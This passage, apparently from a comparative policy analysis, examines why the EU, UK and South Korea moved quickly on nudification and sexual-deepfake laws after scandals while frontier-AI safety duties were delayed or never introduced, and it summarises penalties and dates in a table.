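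The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025 to make the AI Act easier for companies to follow. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and lending, but kept the original dates for the frontier duties. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026 but will now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

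The official reason for delaying the high-risk rules is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. But the delay also resembles what happened in the United States, where broad bills against algorithmic discrimination did worse than frontier bills. The high-risk rules affect businesses throughout the economy, many of them European, while the frontier duties affect a small number of mostly American developers. If legislators had mainly been unwilling to regulate speculative harms, they would probably have delayed the frontier duties first.

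The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that undress people in images. The Commission had not proposed one, but the Grok scandal began a few weeks after it published its plan, and the Parliament and the member states then both asked for a ban. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, supported the ban because existing EU rules mainly dealt with how platforms spread such images. Negotiators agreed on the package in May, and the Parliament approved it on 16 June, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers approve nudifier app ban in AI omnibus package* (2026). The ban took effect on 2 December, about eleven months after the scandal began.

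Under the ban, a company may not offer an AI system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also may not offer a general image generator without adequate safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it. Businesses and other professional users may not use AI to make such material. The ban does not apply to people using AI for purely personal reasons, although other laws may punish them.

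Legislators still let a company build a model that can produce nudity, and they require only safeguards that are reasonable for the kind of system and how the company releases it. The release method matters for open models because their developers can't monitor what users do with them.

A developer that sells a tool for making fake nudes can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. That is more than twice the maximum for breaking the frontier duties, which cover risks such as a model helping someone attack a power grid. The difference is partly because the AI Act reserves its highest fines for prohibited practices.

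Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the day the ban began, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. One day is too soon to judge the ban's effect, and the Commission had already asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to stop such tools from spreading.

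The ban passed quickly partly because it was in a package with a deadline. Legislators wanted to adopt the Omnibus before 2 August 2026, when the original high-risk rules would otherwise have applied. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, called the ban "a key part of the Parliament’s mandate", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The ban may have made the package easier to accept for members who disliked the delays, though that doesn't prove anyone agreed to the delays in exchange for the ban. The White House had tried to combine child safety and preemption in a similar way, but failed.

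### Two promises in one British manifesto

Britain comes closest to a controlled comparison, because one government had the same mandate and the same parliament for both kinds of law. In a single sentence of its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Labour then won a majority of more than 150 seats in the House of Commons.

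On 5 February 2025 the House of Lords agreed to an amendment making it a crime to create an intimate deepfake, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*. Sharing one was already a crime. The amended bill, which mostly dealt with other subjects such as digital identity, became law in June. The offence covers making an intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to make one, even if the image is never made.

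But the offence could not be used until ministers brought it into force, and they had not done so when the Grok scandal began around the end of December. Some critics accused the government of "dragging its heels", according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images*. Justice minister Levitt said in *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026) that the delay was to give the courts and police time to prepare.

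On 15 January another justice minister signed the regulations that brought the offence into force on 6 February. Her letter to a parliamentary committee, *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images* (Davies-Jones, 2026), mentioned the "intense public concern in recent weeks". The scandal therefore probably made the government act sooner, whatever preparations remained, but it didn't create the offence, which Parliament had approved six months earlier. The scandal had much the same effect on the US Senate, which had already passed the DEFIANCE Act once.

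The creation offence punishes individuals and puts no duty on AI developers. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can separately fine platforms up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for failing to deal with intimate deepfakes, and in April 2026 Parliament was considering a 48-hour removal rule like the one in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to DLA Piper's *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (2026).

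The government did not legislate on the other half of the manifesto sentence in the same period. In July 2024 the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, said ministers would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Press reports in 2025 said that ministers had held back the planned bill to avoid a conflict with the Trump administration, and later that they wanted a broader bill that also dealt with copyright. When the deepfake offence came into force, almost 19 months after the speech, the government had still not introduced a frontier bill. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models but relies on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

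The government never brought its promised frontier law to a vote in Parliament. One reason may be that this law required much more work than the promised deepfake offence. Legislators could add a deepfake offence to an unrelated bill in one section, while a frontier law would have to define the models, create enforcement powers and give a regulator the staff to use them. A reluctant government can easily postpone that much work, especially if no victims are pressing for it.

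### South Korea's school scandal and its AI Basic Act

In August 2024 South Koreans learned that users of the messaging app Telegram were sharing fake sexual images of schoolgirls and students, often in groups organised by school. Many of the suspects were teenagers. On 26 September the National Assembly passed amendments to the country's law on sexual crimes.

In 2020, South Korea had made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes for distribution, punishable by up to five years in prison. The amendments raised the maximum to seven years and removed the need to prove that the creator meant to distribute the images. They also made it a crime to possess or watch them, with up to three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won (about $22,000). This is stricter than the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which does not punish people who only watch deepfakes.

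The same Assembly passed the AI Basic Act three months later, less than two weeks after it impeached the president for declaring martial law. The opposition controlled the Assembly, but the ruling and opposition parties agreed on the AI law to make the country more competitive in AI, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). An earlier version had lapsed that May, when the previous Assembly's term ended.

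South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It mostly promotes the AI industry and regulates particular uses, but it also requires safety measures for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The science ministry chose that threshold partly because American rules used it. Developers may have to prepare a risk management plan and protect users throughout the system's life, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

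*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) describes South Korea as the first country to set formal safety requirements for frontier AI. This is true only because the EU, whose duties had applied since August 2025, is not a country. The Korean rules also have confusing categories. "High-performance" systems are those above the computing threshold, while "high-impact" systems are those used in sensitive areas. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system can be both and have to follow two sets of rules.

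Critics asked the ministry to suspend the Act's duties. The ministry refused, but promised to enforce them flexibly and to suspend fines temporarily, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). The news site AlgeriaTech reports that fines will start in January 2027 and reach at most 30 million won per violation, such as ignoring an order to correct a problem.

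That is the same as the maximum fine for watching a sexual deepfake, which can also lead to prison. A fine that size would hardly affect a company as large as OpenAI. AlgeriaTech adds that the ministry can already suspend a service it considers a safety threat. A suspension would cost a developer far more, so the strength of the Korean duties depends on whether the ministry is willing to use this power.

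### What institutions and domestic developers can explain

| Measure | Main trigger | Enacted | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | Grok scandal, from late December 2025 | July 2026 | December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU frontier duties | ChatGPT, November 2022 | June 2024 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
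| UK creation offence | Manifesto promise; Grok scandal hastened its start | June 2025 | February 2026 | Criminal conviction |
| UK frontier law | Manifesto promise, 2024 | No bill by February 2026 | – | – |
| South Korean deepfake amendments | School scandal, August 2024 | September 2024 | October 2024 | Seven years in prison |
| South Korean frontier duties | No single event | December 2024 | January 2026 | 30 million won, with fines suspended at first |

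In all three places, legislators or ministers responded to a deepfake scandal within weeks or months, while frontier rules took years to pass, if they passed at all. The Hugging Face attack gave the Commission a reason to use the EU's frontier rules but did not speed them up, as they were already about to become enforceable.

The American legislative process can't be the whole reason that frontier bills stall. The British government controls most of the parliamentary timetable and, with a large majority, can usually pass what it wants, yet it produced no frontier bill. The EU and South Korea both enacted frontier-AI duties, even though EU laws need the approval of both the Parliament and a large majority of member states, and South Korea's president and Assembly were from rival parties. Procedure matters more once a bill has been introduced, but whether one is introduced depends mainly on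 whether the people who control the agenda want it.

The frontier duties in the EU and South Korea were also part of much larger laws. European legislators added theirs to a bill they had been negotiating for more than a year, and South Korea put its duties in a law designed mainly to help its AI industry. Unlike California, New York and Illinois, neither had to pass a bill solely about catastrophic risk, so the EU and South Korean votes are weaker evidence that legislators were worried about such risks. But adding frontier rules to a larger bill does not always help. Doug Fiefia combined them with child protection in Utah and failed, and Britain's reported plan for a broader bill seems only to have caused delay.

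The effect of party systems is harder to assess. South Korea's parties agreed on an AI law during a constitutional crisis, so bitter rivalry doesn't always prevent such a law. But they were agreeing to promote an industry that both wanted to grow, and safety duties were a small part of the law. It is unclear whether they would have agreed on a bill that did little except impose duties, like the ones American legislators have been arguing about.

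The location of the developers may matter more. Legislators may regulate frontier models more readily when the duties fall on companies elsewhere. The frontier duties in the EU and South Korea fall mostly on American companies, and the three models that CSIS lists above 10²⁶ operations all came from OpenAI or xAI. In Europe, two of the governments that resisted the duties had promising developers of their own. California is a serious counterexample, since it is home to most of the leading developers and passed the first American frontier law. Laws can also be harder to enforce against foreign companies, because those companies' government may retaliate, as Trump has threatened to do.

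Three cases are too few to separate these causes, because the EU, the UK and South Korea differ in legislative procedure, political parties, AI developers and relations with the United States. All three are also wealthy democracies that considered both kinds of law, so they provide no evidence about countries that considered neither.

The cases are also connected to one another and to the United States. The Grok scandal hastened action in London, Brussels and Washington within the same few months. South Korea borrowed its computing threshold from American rules. CSIS found that many of the same companies, experts and campaigners helped shape frontier rules in both Europe and the American states. Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and, shortly after Newsom vetoed it, began work on the EU's code of practice. Similar rules in several places may therefore reflect one international debate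 rather than several legislatures reaching the same conclusion separately.
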